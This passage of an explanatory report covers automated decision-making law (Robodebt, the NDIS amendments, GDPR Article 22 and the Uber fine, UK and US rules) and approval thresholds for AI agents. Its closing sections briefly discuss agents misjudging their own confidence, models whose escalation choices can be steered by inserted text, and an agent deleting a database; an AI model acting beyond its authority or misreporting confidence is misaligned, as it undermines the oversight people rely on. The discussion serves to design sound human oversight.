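The Robodebt scheme applied a fixed rule that assumed people earned their income evenly over time, and this was wrong in law. Benefits for students and unemployed people depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office usually knew only what an employer had paid over a longer period. People who disputed the resulting debt sometimes had to find payslips from several years earlier.

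Suppose a student worked for half the year, earning A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and correctly claimed benefits for the other 13, when she earned nothing. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real formula), the calculation would show an overpayment of A$200 in every fortnight when she claimed. She would receive a demand for A$2,600 although she owed nothing.

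Under social security law, a person owed a debt only if they had received more than their entitlement, which depended on actual fortnightly earnings. Averaged income could give an official reason to investigate, but it could not show what somebody had earned in a given fortnight. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme began, but the government went ahead without changing the legislation. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato had brought over her own debt, the government conceded that averaged income was not enough to establish that she owed anything.

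In a later class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected an average of nearly A$2,000 each from about 381,000 of them. Besides refunding money and cancelling debts, the government paid A$112 million, including legal costs, to settle the case. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. These sums do not measure all of the harm. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

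The commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two of its 57 recommendations, both reproduced by the Attorney-General's Department, concerned automation in general. In Recommendation 17.1, the commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. It also said that people should have a clear way to seek review, departmental websites should explain in plain language how automation works, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias.

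Section 6A had allowed computers to make social security decisions for well over a decade when Robodebt began. That did not make the scheme lawful, because a calculation attributed to the department head has no more legal force than one the department head does by hand. A ban on automating discretion would not have stopped the scheme, since dividing an annual income by 26 involves no discretion. Someone needed to check that the formula matched the statute and have the power to stop the scheme if it did not.

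### Australia's 2026 disability insurance law

In 2026 the Australian government proposed giving the NDIS, which pays out more than A$50 billion a year, much broader authority to automate. Section 59B, as described in the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), lets the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for computer programs to act under certain provisions of the NDIS legislation. As in section 6A, the law treats the program's action as the chief executive's own. Section 59B(4) extends automation to exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind.

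The government's main reason was the volume of claims. The agency handles more than 660,000 a day, and computers already process many of them. Even at one minute per claim, checking them all by hand would take about 11,000 hours every day. The government wanted express legal authority for this processing, and argued that people would get faster and more consistent service. The provisions open to automation from the start cover payments, claims, maximum prices and the contents of existing support plans. The minister can add others, possibly including checks on an applicant's age and residence, through an instrument that either house of Parliament may veto.

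The government also argued that section 59B(4) is narrower than it sounds. Before a program can take an action involving judgement, section 59D requires the chief executive to publish a "standard operating procedure instrument". The instrument must describe circumstances in which the judgement should always go a particular way, and a computer must be able to tell whether those circumstances exist. For example, the program might approve a person's request for equipment if the item is on an approved list, costs less than a set amount and fits their existing plan. It refers every other case, such as a request for something unusual, to a member of staff.

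If these conditions work as intended, the chief executive exercises the judgement once, in advance, and the program applies the result. The word "always" makes this difficult. The NDIS normally rejects a claim that would exceed the funding in a person's plan, and a program can check this by comparing two numbers. But the law also lets the agency pay more when the person has been a victim of fraud, and the government expects people to make that decision. Unless somebody has recorded the fraud where the program will look for it, the program will treat the claim like any other overspend and won't refer it to a person.

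Brennan and colleagues thought section 59B(4) was unprecedented in Australian law. They argued that discretion should generally stay with people, except where automating it clearly benefits the person affected, and they noted that the government's examples of automation all involved rejecting claims. The revised memorandum has since added the equipment example, which ends in approval, but it still proposes automatic rejections. Brennan and colleagues also objected to letting the minister extend automation to almost any NDIS decision after finding it "appropriate", because Parliament would then be approving systems in principle before anyone had shown that they worked.

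Their most practical objection is that mistakes may go uncorrected. The chief executive may replace a program's action that is not "correct or preferable", but may not delegate this power to staff. If the software wrongly rejected one claim in 10,000, the chief executive would have 66 errors a day to correct. The chief executive also has no duty to consider each request. The government replies that people keep any existing right to ask for a fresh decision on the merits. But the law creates no new rights of this kind, so a person without one would depend on the chief executive, a complaint or a court.

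Brennan and colleagues also feared that the chief executive could not internally review a decision that the law treats as the chief executive's own. This concern is less persuasive, because section 59B(6) expressly removes that obstacle for decisions made by a computer. Section 59E is more troubling. It requires the chief executive to take all reasonable steps to ensure that automated actions are ones the law permits, and to tell people when a computer has made a decision that already requires a notice, but breaching either duty does not invalidate the decision. The government says thousands of daily payments would otherwise be uncertain, and courts can still overturn a decision that is unlawful for another reason. Even so, an agency that neglects its testing can keep relying on the results until somebody shows a particular decision was wrong.

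The safeguards also do not cover software that only advises staff, which needs no authorisation under section 59B. Brennan and colleagues give the example of I-CAN, a tool for assessing how much support a person needs. Under government plans announced in 2025, staff would interview the person and enter the answers, but could not change the budget the tool produced. They could only request another assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson denied that this was an automated system, because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. By the test of real authority it is one, at least in setting the budget.

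Parliament made only modest changes to the automation provisions. On 1 July the House of Representatives agreed that the chief executive must publish a proposed standard operating procedure instrument on the agency's website seven days before making it. The Australian Greens said their negotiations with the government had secured greater transparency on automated decisions, but they still opposed the bill. A week's notice lets disability organisations spot a bad rule before it takes effect, but gives them little time to persuade anyone to change it.

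The Senate made further amendments on 18 August. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists none to the automation provisions, so section 59B(4) appears to be unchanged. Some of the other changes address problems seen in Robodebt. The agency must tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a reply, and explain any decision to recover the money. The Senate also agreed that a request to reassess a plan counts as refused if the agency has not decided it within 90 days. Such a refusal involves no mental process, but the person can now seek review of it. The majority's approach in *Pintarich* could deny people that kind of protection.

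Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) page lists it as in force as Act No. 66 of 2026. The government cited 63 amendments across both houses as evidence that it had listened. The Greens and some independents still considered the automation powers too broad, abilityNEWS reported.

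### Attempts at a general law

More than three years after the Royal Commission reported, Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one in late 2024, and in May 2026 Brennan and colleagues complained that it had published no findings since. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to use automated decision-making and found that only four disclosed using it. Without that disclosure, people may not know that a computer made a decision they might want to question.

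Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) on 7 September 2026 to create a single standard for the whole government. Agencies would have to be open about where they use automation, and people would have to oversee high-risk decisions and be able to override them. Anyone affected would have a right to a fast review. Chaney argued that the government was dealing with failures one system at a time. Her main example was a tool that determined older people's aged care funding and did not allow human assessors to override its results. The government eventually allowed an override, but Chaney says it applies only where the result is "clearly incorrect" and does nothing for people who use other services.

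In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a separate framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, with the stated aim of making them fair, accurate and transparent. It has not said publicly that it will support Chaney's bill, which cannot pass the House of Representatives without government votes. Until one of these proposals becomes law, a person's safeguards will depend on which of many statutes the agency is using.

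## Decisions that the law keeps for people

Unlike Australia, the European Union has had a general law on automated decisions since 1995, and it covers companies as well as government agencies. Its current version, Article 22 of the GDPR, limits the significant decisions that software may make about a person on its own. Britain and some American states have since adopted different rules.

A reserved decision is one that law or policy requires a person to make. Few of these laws reserve a decision completely. Most let software decide in some circumstances, and several require a person only to confirm the result, or to reconsider it if somebody complains.

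### What Article 22 restricts

The rule began with a French data protection act of January 1978, which barred courts from basing any assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Government offices and companies could use such a profile, but not as their only basis for a decision. The EU adopted a similar rule in its 1995 data protection directive. While drafting it, the European Commission warned that a computer's answer can look so objective that an official gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility. The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018.

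Article 22 applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. In joint guidelines in 2018, European regulators interpreted "solely" to mean without meaningful human involvement, and said the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the result. On their interpretation, a company can't avoid Article 22 by paying somebody to click "confirm" on whatever the software produces. The Dutch data protection authority went a little further in draft guidance in March 2025, arguing that reviewers must also use their power to overrule the software when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

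Courts have also examined companies' claims of human review. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a case in which four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic.

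A decision has a legal effect if it changes somebody's rights, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a state benefit. A decision is "similarly significant" if it affects someone about as much without changing their legal rights. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Choosing which advertisement to show someone is usually not significant enough to qualify.

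It is less clear whether the law keeps small decisions for people when software repeats them thousands of times. The foundation WIE International is suing Uber in the Netherlands over the software that sets drivers' pay for each ride and chooses which driver gets it. According to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the foundation claims that the software breaches Article 22 because it determines which rides and income drivers can get. Missing one €12 fare does a driver little harm, but a year of such decisions determines what the driver earns. The outcome may depend on whether the court considers the decisions one at a time or together.

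Even a significant decision may be fully automated in three situations:

- The decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face further limits. None of the exceptions gives an employer much freedom. Regulators have read "necessary" strictly, so convenience alone does not justify automation, and the validity of consent is doubtful when a worker would lose the job for refusing.

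In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a prohibition, although its text describes a "right". The prohibition applies even if nobody objects to a company's automated decision.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software suspend and remove drivers, and for telling them too little about it. The only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023 for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

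In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, took complaints from 171 French Uber drivers to the French regulator, the CNIL. Because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, the Dutch authority led the investigation under the GDPR's rules for cross-border cases. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* records that the conduct under investigation ran from 2018 to 2022.

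During those years, Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. It suspended some drivers when it detected signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours to inflate a fare, or trips that a driver seemed to have accepted without intending to complete them. Low ratings could also lead to a suspension. According to the authority, the software permanently deactivated the accounts of some drivers whose ratings stayed low.

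CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) summarises the main finding about Uber's decisions to block drivers' accounts as a "complete absence of human intervention". The decisions were significant because a blocked driver could not earn anything through Uber. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that a person should have looked at them first. The authority says Uber has now stopped the violations.

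Uber disputes both the findings and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not make them permanent without a human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations.

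The two sides therefore disagree about whether software alone permanently ended some drivers' access. Records of who made each decision, and when, would be the best evidence. The two sides may be closer on the facts of the temporary fraud suspensions, because Uber does not deny in its replies that software imposed them. There, they may disagree about whether a short suspension is significant enough for Article 22 to apply, though even a week without fares is a serious loss for a full-time driver.

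Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure is a poor measure of how many people lost income, because it covers only one year of the period and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. The authority calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%.

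The same French complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024, and Uber is contesting both. Companies often win such challenges or delay payment for years. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation for them.

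### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The article would begin by stating that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" if one of the three existing exceptions applied, instead of beginning with a person's right. A company relying on the contract exception could automate the decision even if a person could have made it. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording.

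EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. As written, both versions forbid automated decisions outside the same three exceptions, so the change to the opening words matters less than the change to the contract exception. Suppose a bank has staff who could assess loan applications but wants software to do it. Under the present article, an applicant can argue that the bank could use its staff, so automation isn't necessary, but the Commission's wording would remove that argument.

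PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the proposed text. Uber could have answered the objection that its managers were able to make these decisions. But it would still have had to show that the deactivations were necessary for its contracts with drivers, give drivers a way to reach a person, and tell them about the automation.

The Council, which represents the member states, resisted the change. Its first compromise appeared to drop the new structure, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By April the Council was working from a text that kept the prohibition with limited exemptions, according to the explanatory note in its *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The point about contracts moved to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles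 but not to override them, so this version would give the bank some help, but less than the Commission intended. The Council's May draft (Council of the European Union, 2026) again opened with the right not to be subject to such a decision.

The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the Council approved its overall negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament was still debating the package in mid-November and must adopt its own position before negotiations with the Council can start. For now, Article 22 applies as it has since 2018.

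Another part of the package could make the article harder to enforce even if its wording stays the same. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec applied the Commission's proposal to four past workplace cases. In some of them, Uber and Ola drivers had used their right of access to personal data to find out how the companies' software affected their work. The proposal would give a company more grounds to refuse such a request, for example if the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. Drivers who cannot find out whether a person was involved in a decision have little chance of proving that it was fully automated.

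### Britain's more permissive rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions from February 2026. In most cases, a company no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision. It may instead rely on its "legitimate interests", meaning a reasonable purpose of its own that is not outweighed by the interests of the people affected. Decisions that use sensitive data remain more restricted.

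In Britain, the company must tell people about the automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A lender could let software refuse a loan without showing that automation was necessary, provided that the rejected applicant could have a person review the case. Mills & Reeve cautions in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) that Uber's process would not necessarily have been lawful in Britain, because a company that omits these safeguards cannot rely on the more permissive British rule.

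The British approach saves time because staff review only contested cases, but the person affected has to request the review. In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five people did not know that they had a right to human intervention. If British awareness is similar, many people will accept wrong decisions because they do not know they can challenge them. People who have just lost their income may also be the least able to spend time on a complaint.

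### California and Colorado

California has passed separate rules for employers and for businesses that deal with consumers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, it bars most employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss somebody. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision using the data the system used or other relevant information, such as the employee's work or past evaluations. The employer must then tell the employee about the system and the human check, and describe the data on request.

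The Act excludes gig workers, so it probably wouldn't help drivers like the French complainants. Employees can't sue under it for lost wages, but they can bring an action on the state's behalf, with civil penalties of $500 per violation. The National Law Review argues that these remedies are too weak and that workers need a right to sue for their own losses.

California's privacy regulations cover a wider range of decisions, including those about jobs, housing, education, financial services and healthcare. Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for these purposes must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A reviewer counts as a human decision-maker only if they understand and evaluate the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the result. If no reviewer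 meets these conditions, consumers can generally opt out of the automated decision, unless the business offers a qualifying human appeal or meets one of the narrower exceptions for hiring and employment.

Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, replaced an earlier AI law that had never taken full effect. From 1 January 2027, it applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, including software that only advises, which Article 22 of the GDPR often does not cover. But Colorado requires less human involvement. A company may let the software decide, though it must explain the software's role within 30 days if the result is unfavourable. The person affected can then ask for human review and reconsideration, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender might argue that reviewing every refusal of a $200 credit limit would cost more than the loans were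 worth.

The state cannot enforce these duties yet. The US Department of Justice joined a lawsuit against Colorado's original law in April, and on 27 April the court approved an order restraining the state's Attorney General. The order also covers the replacement law. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains that it bars the Attorney General from investigating or enforcing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a forthcoming request for an injunction. The plaintiff need not file that request until 28 days after Colorado finishes its regulations, which were still in progress this autumn. If the court ruled on 1 March 2027, for example, the Attorney General could not pursue anything that happened before 16 March. Companies still have to comply with the law from January, because the order does not strike it down.

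### Deciding, corroborating and reviewing

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber, contains the strictest of the general employment rules. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. Unlike Article 22, the directive makes no exception for contracts or consent.

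| Law | Applies from | What a person must do | What software may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Decide, or be available on request if the contract or consent exception applies | Minor decisions, and significant ones within an exception |
| Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Decide | Flag a worker for suspension or removal |
| UK's 2025 Act | February 2026 | Be available afterwards | Make most significant decisions that do not use sensitive data |
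| California, SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | Corroborate | Score staff and recommend discipline or dismissal |
| California, privacy rules | 1 January 2027 for existing uses | Take a real part in the decision, or hear an appeal, if the business does not offer an opt-out | Decide about people who have not opted out |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | Review an unfavourable result on request, where commercially reasonable | Make the initial decision |

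The difference between these duties can determine whether someone keeps their job. Suppose warehouse software recommends dismissing a worker who has packed 20% fewer boxes than colleagues over the past month. The figure is correct, but a supervisor had moved the worker to the aisle with the heaviest goods.

Suppose software selects a worker for dismissal because of a 20% shortfall in packing output, which was caused by heavy goods. If a manager must decide, the worker keeps the job until the manager has considered the case, and a conscientious manager would ask why the output fell. A manager who only has to corroborate the decision could confirm the shortfall from the same packing figures and approve the dismissal. California lets the manager consult other records but does not require it if the original data support the result. If a person only has to be available for a review, the software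 can dismiss the worker first, and nobody will learn about the heavy goods unless the worker knows about the right to a review and uses it.

A stronger verb does not guarantee a better decision, since a manager who must decide can still approve every recommendation without reading it.

### Biometric identification

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This requirement adds to the Act's general duty of human oversight for high-risk systems.

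The word "separately" is important. If two reviewers each miss one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If the second reviewer trusts the first, both will still miss about one in ten. People looking at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake even when they don't confer, so the real rate is probably between these two figures.

EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the rule where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and these are among the bodies most likely to use such systems. The rule has not yet taken effect, because the EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed the main duties for this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. A narrower rule already applies when police use live identification in public places, which the Act allows only in limited cases. Police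 may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

### Weapons and nuclear use

The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each target, though many people read it that way. A commander may exercise the judgement earlier, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon that will then select and engage targets itself.

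U.S. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. It exempts some systems, including ones that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, where a person might not have time to approve each interception. The department can change the directive without a vote in Congress because it is a policy and not a statute.

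Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons, although these too are mostly political statements. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower because it does not cover the information a leader relies on. If software reported an attack and a president had ten minutes to respond, the president would hold formal authority but depend almost entirely on the software's warning. None of these statements gives other countries a way to check that a government is keeping its promise.

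### The case for keeping a person

One argument for reserving decisions for people is that anyone facing serious harm deserves to have somebody consider their case first. A driver who automatically loses their income when their rating drops from 4.6 to 4.5 has not had that consideration, even if the rating is accurate. This argument from dignity is most persuasive for decisions such as dismissal or detention, and much less so for a parking permit. It also assumes that the person deciding will really consider the case, since an official who spends ten seconds on a file shows the applicant little more respect than a program does.

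People can also notice circumstances that a system's designers did not foresee. For example, a driver may have made a detour because the police had closed a road. In 1978 a computer could take account of the closure only if somebody had recorded it in the right field. Current AI systems can read the driver's explanation, ask for a photograph and check traffic reports, so this reason for leaving decisions to people is weaker than it was. It still holds when the driver has no way to offer an explanation, or when only a visit or a conversation would reveal the deciding fact.

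The argument from accountability depends less on what software can do. A manager who dismisses somebody can be asked for reasons, and can lose their job for acting dishonestly. Requiring a manager to decide therefore gives an identifiable person a motive to get it right. But although accountability requires somebody to answer for the system, it doesn't require a person to make every decision, because the law can hold the company responsible. The Dutch authority, for example, fined Uber and not an individual employee.

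### The case against

People make biased and inconsistent decisions, so reserving a decision for them can make it worse. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using records of New York City bail hearings, where judges had to estimate whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated its decisions. It could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

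Those figures come from a simulation. The team also faced the selective labels problem, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. It dealt with this partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Judges may also have had aims that were not built into the algorithm, such as keeping a parent at home with children. Even so, the possible gains are large enough that a legislature shouldn't assume a human decision is safer. A law could let judges use the prediction and leave the decision to them, but they could then ignore the prediction in the cases where it would have helped most.

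Requiring a person to decide can cause delays that hurt the people the rule is meant to protect. If a thief uses a stolen bank card at three in the morning, the customer wants the bank's software to block it immediately, not wait for an employee to arrive. Cost matters most when there are many small decisions. A lender that handles 10,000 applications a day and spends ten minutes on each would need more than 200 full-time staff, and borrowers would probably pay for them through higher charges.

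Human review of rare and serious decisions need not be expensive. By Uber's own figures, it deactivated 126 European drivers for low ratings in 2021. Spending an hour reviewing each case would have taken one employee a little over three weeks. Suspected fraud is harder to handle because a dishonest driver can keep cheating customers until a person reviews the case, but letting software act first can deprive an honest driver of income. A sensible compromise might be to let software suspend an account for a few hours, then restore it automatically unless a person has confirmed the suspension. Whether Article 22 would allow this without one of its exceptions depends on how much income a driver can lose before the effect is significant. The Dutch courts could decide that question in Uber's appeal.

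## Setting the threshold for decisions that need no approval

An organisation can choose whether its software needs approval for a decision, unless the law reserves that decision for a person. Checking every decision is slow and expensive, but without checks the most damaging mistakes get through. The usual compromise is an approval threshold, the level of value, risk or uncertainty above which a system must get a person's authorisation before acting.

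### Comparing a mistake with a check

Suppose the shop opens a European branch and wants its refund agent to pay small claims without asking. The head of customer service can work out how small from four quantities:

- **p** is the probability that a refund the agent proposes is wrong.
- **L** is the loss if the shop pays a wrong refund, which here is the amount of the refund.
- **r** is the cost of having a person review it.
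- **c** is the share of wrong refunds that the reviewer catches.

Without review, the shop loses an average of p × L on a refund of L. Review costs r and prevents a share c of that loss, which saves p × c × L. It therefore pays for itself when the refund is larger than r/(p × c).

If an employee earning €30 an hour spends eight minutes on each review, a review costs €4. If the agent is wrong about 2% of refunds and the employee catches 80% of the errors, the threshold is 4/(0.02 × 0.8), or €250. Reviewing a €100 refund would prevent an average loss of €1.60, while reviewing a €500 refund would prevent €8.

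The calculation leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. If the employee wrongly refuses 1% of good claims, and each refusal costs the shop €30 in lost business, these mistakes add about 29 cents to the average cost of a review and raise the threshold to about €268. The change is small for a shop but would be large for a hospital where a wrong refusal delays treatment.

The shop also has to measure p correctly. *Minimal Oversight* (2026), a paper on how to govern delegated AI systems, argues that an agent's authority should depend on how often it is right before anyone corrects it. If staff review every refund and catch 80% of the errors, only 0.4% of the refunds that reach customers are wrong. A manager who used that figure for p would get a threshold of €1,250, which is five times too high because the figure leaves out the agent's errors that staff caught.

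### Why weak review is no reason to trust the machine

If the reviewer catches only 10% of errors, the formula gives a threshold of €2,000. Taken literally, this means the shop should give its agent more freedom because the staff are bad at checking its decisions.

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares only one kind of review with no review. Paying a €1,500 refund that has a 2% chance of being wrong costs the shop an average of €30 in mistakes. Weak review raises the total to €31, because it prevents €3 of losses but costs €4 in staff time. A review that also costs €4 but catches 80% of errors brings the total down to €10. The shop should therefore improve the review, for example by giving staff the customer's full history. Even a 40-minute review costing €20 would be worthwhile if it caught 80% of errors, because the total would be €26.

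If the shop cannot find a review that works, it can have a manager investigate each claim independently and make the decision, or stop offering refunds of that size online. Widening the agent's authority makes sense only if the shop would accept the losses that would occur without review. The shop needs to measure the catch rate rather than guess it, because the result depends heavily on it.

The threshold can change the catch rate. An employee who spends eight minutes on each claim can review 60 in an eight-hour day. If a cautious manager lowers the threshold and sends 180 claims, the employee has less than three minutes for each and may miss errors in the large claims that used to get eight minutes each. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, warns that frequent checkpoints can turn into routine approvals and recommends concentrating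 review on consequential actions.

### Asking for more confidence when more is at stake

A single threshold treats all refunds of the same size alike, even though the agent's decision may be almost certainly right for one and close to a guess for another. In papers from 1957 and 1970 on machines that read printed characters, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out how to account for this difference. Such a machine could either name a character or reject it and leave it to a person. Chow showed that the machine should reject a character whenever the chance of misreading it exceeds the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error.

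Chow's rule is the shop's formula applied to one case at a time. It assumes that the person always gets the answer right. Allowing for a reviewer who catches only a share c of errors, the agent should ask when its chance of error on this particular refund is greater than r/(c × L). With the same €4 review and 80% catch rate, the results are:

| Refund | Highest acceptable chance of error | Confidence needed to pay without asking |
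|---|---|---|
| €20 | 25% | 75% |
| €50 | 10% | 90% |
| €100 | 5% | 95% |
| €250 | 2% | 98% |
| €1,000 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, apply a similar idea to AI agents. They define a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions an organisation has authorised in advance. An action belongs in the envelope if the agent has understood the task, relied on permitted evidence, followed a permitted method and stayed within its authority. Since an agent often can't be sure of these things, a second version of the definition sets a minimum probability that all four conditions hold. This minimum can't be lower for a more severe action than for a less severe one.

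One example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act without approval if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. Even then, it may only hold the new fare and draft a message, and buying the ticket needs approval.

Chow's rule concerns whether the machine's answer is right, while the envelope also covers whether the agent may act on it, which makes the test harder to pass. If the agent is 97% sure of each of the four conditions, and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only about 89%. Armesto and Kolb don't say how high the minimum should be, and their paper is a conceptual proposal with no experiments. The shop could take its figures from the table above, but only for losses it can express in money.

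An agent's confidence that an action will succeed also doesn't show that the action is safe. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, points out that high confidence that a harmful action will succeed makes the risk greater. For example, an agent's 99.9% confidence that it can delete a database is not a reason to let it do so.

### When the system misjudges its own confidence

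Both approaches depend on calibration, which means that the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated agent is 98% confident about each of many refunds, about 98% of them should be correct. If only 90% are correct, the agent would still pay a €250 refund without asking, although a €4 review would prevent an average loss of €20. The right threshold for these refunds is €50.

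There is evidence that language models have this problem. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, observes that the confidence current AI systems express is only weakly related to their reliability, whereas people say "I don't know" and hedge in ways their colleagues learn to interpret.

*Nudgeability* (2026) tested how models choose between answering a question themselves and handing the work to a tool, a choice similar to escalation. The experimenters interrupted a model's written reasoning, inserted a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, and let it continue. The models' choices followed these sentences rather than their own competence. A neutral sentence made little difference in most of the 18 experiments, but with one model, Qwen3-32B, it reduced tool use by 31.4 percentage points on a set of reasoning questions. Handing work to a tool is not the same as asking a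 person, and stronger models may do better. Still, a shop that relies on its agent to decide when to ask a person should test how well it does so on the shop's own claims.

A safer design also uses warning signs that do not depend on the model's confidence. Armesto and Kolb list several, including conflicting sources, repeated attempts at the same step, and requests that another system has refused. The refund agent could pass a claim to staff, regardless of its confidence, whenever the order number is missing or the customer's account of the delivery contradicts the courier's.

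### Splitting a large decision into small ones

A fraudster can stay below a limit on each payment, as with the forty refunds under $50. With the €250 threshold, ten claims of €240 would bring in €2,400 without review. The 2% error rate is an average over all customers, most of them honest, so it greatly understates the rate for a fraudster's claims, which is close to 100%.

The remedy is a cumulative cap. The shop might let the agent pay a customer up to €250 in any 30 days and require staff approval for anything more. An honest customer who returns two coats would then have to wait for the second refund, but the fraudster would get one payment instead of ten. Since one person can open ten accounts, the shop would also need caps for each bank card and delivery address. Armesto and Kolb point out that an organisation may need to prohibit a sequence of actions even though it permits each one.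 Besides cumulative risk, they give the example of a person who may draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not both for the same payment.

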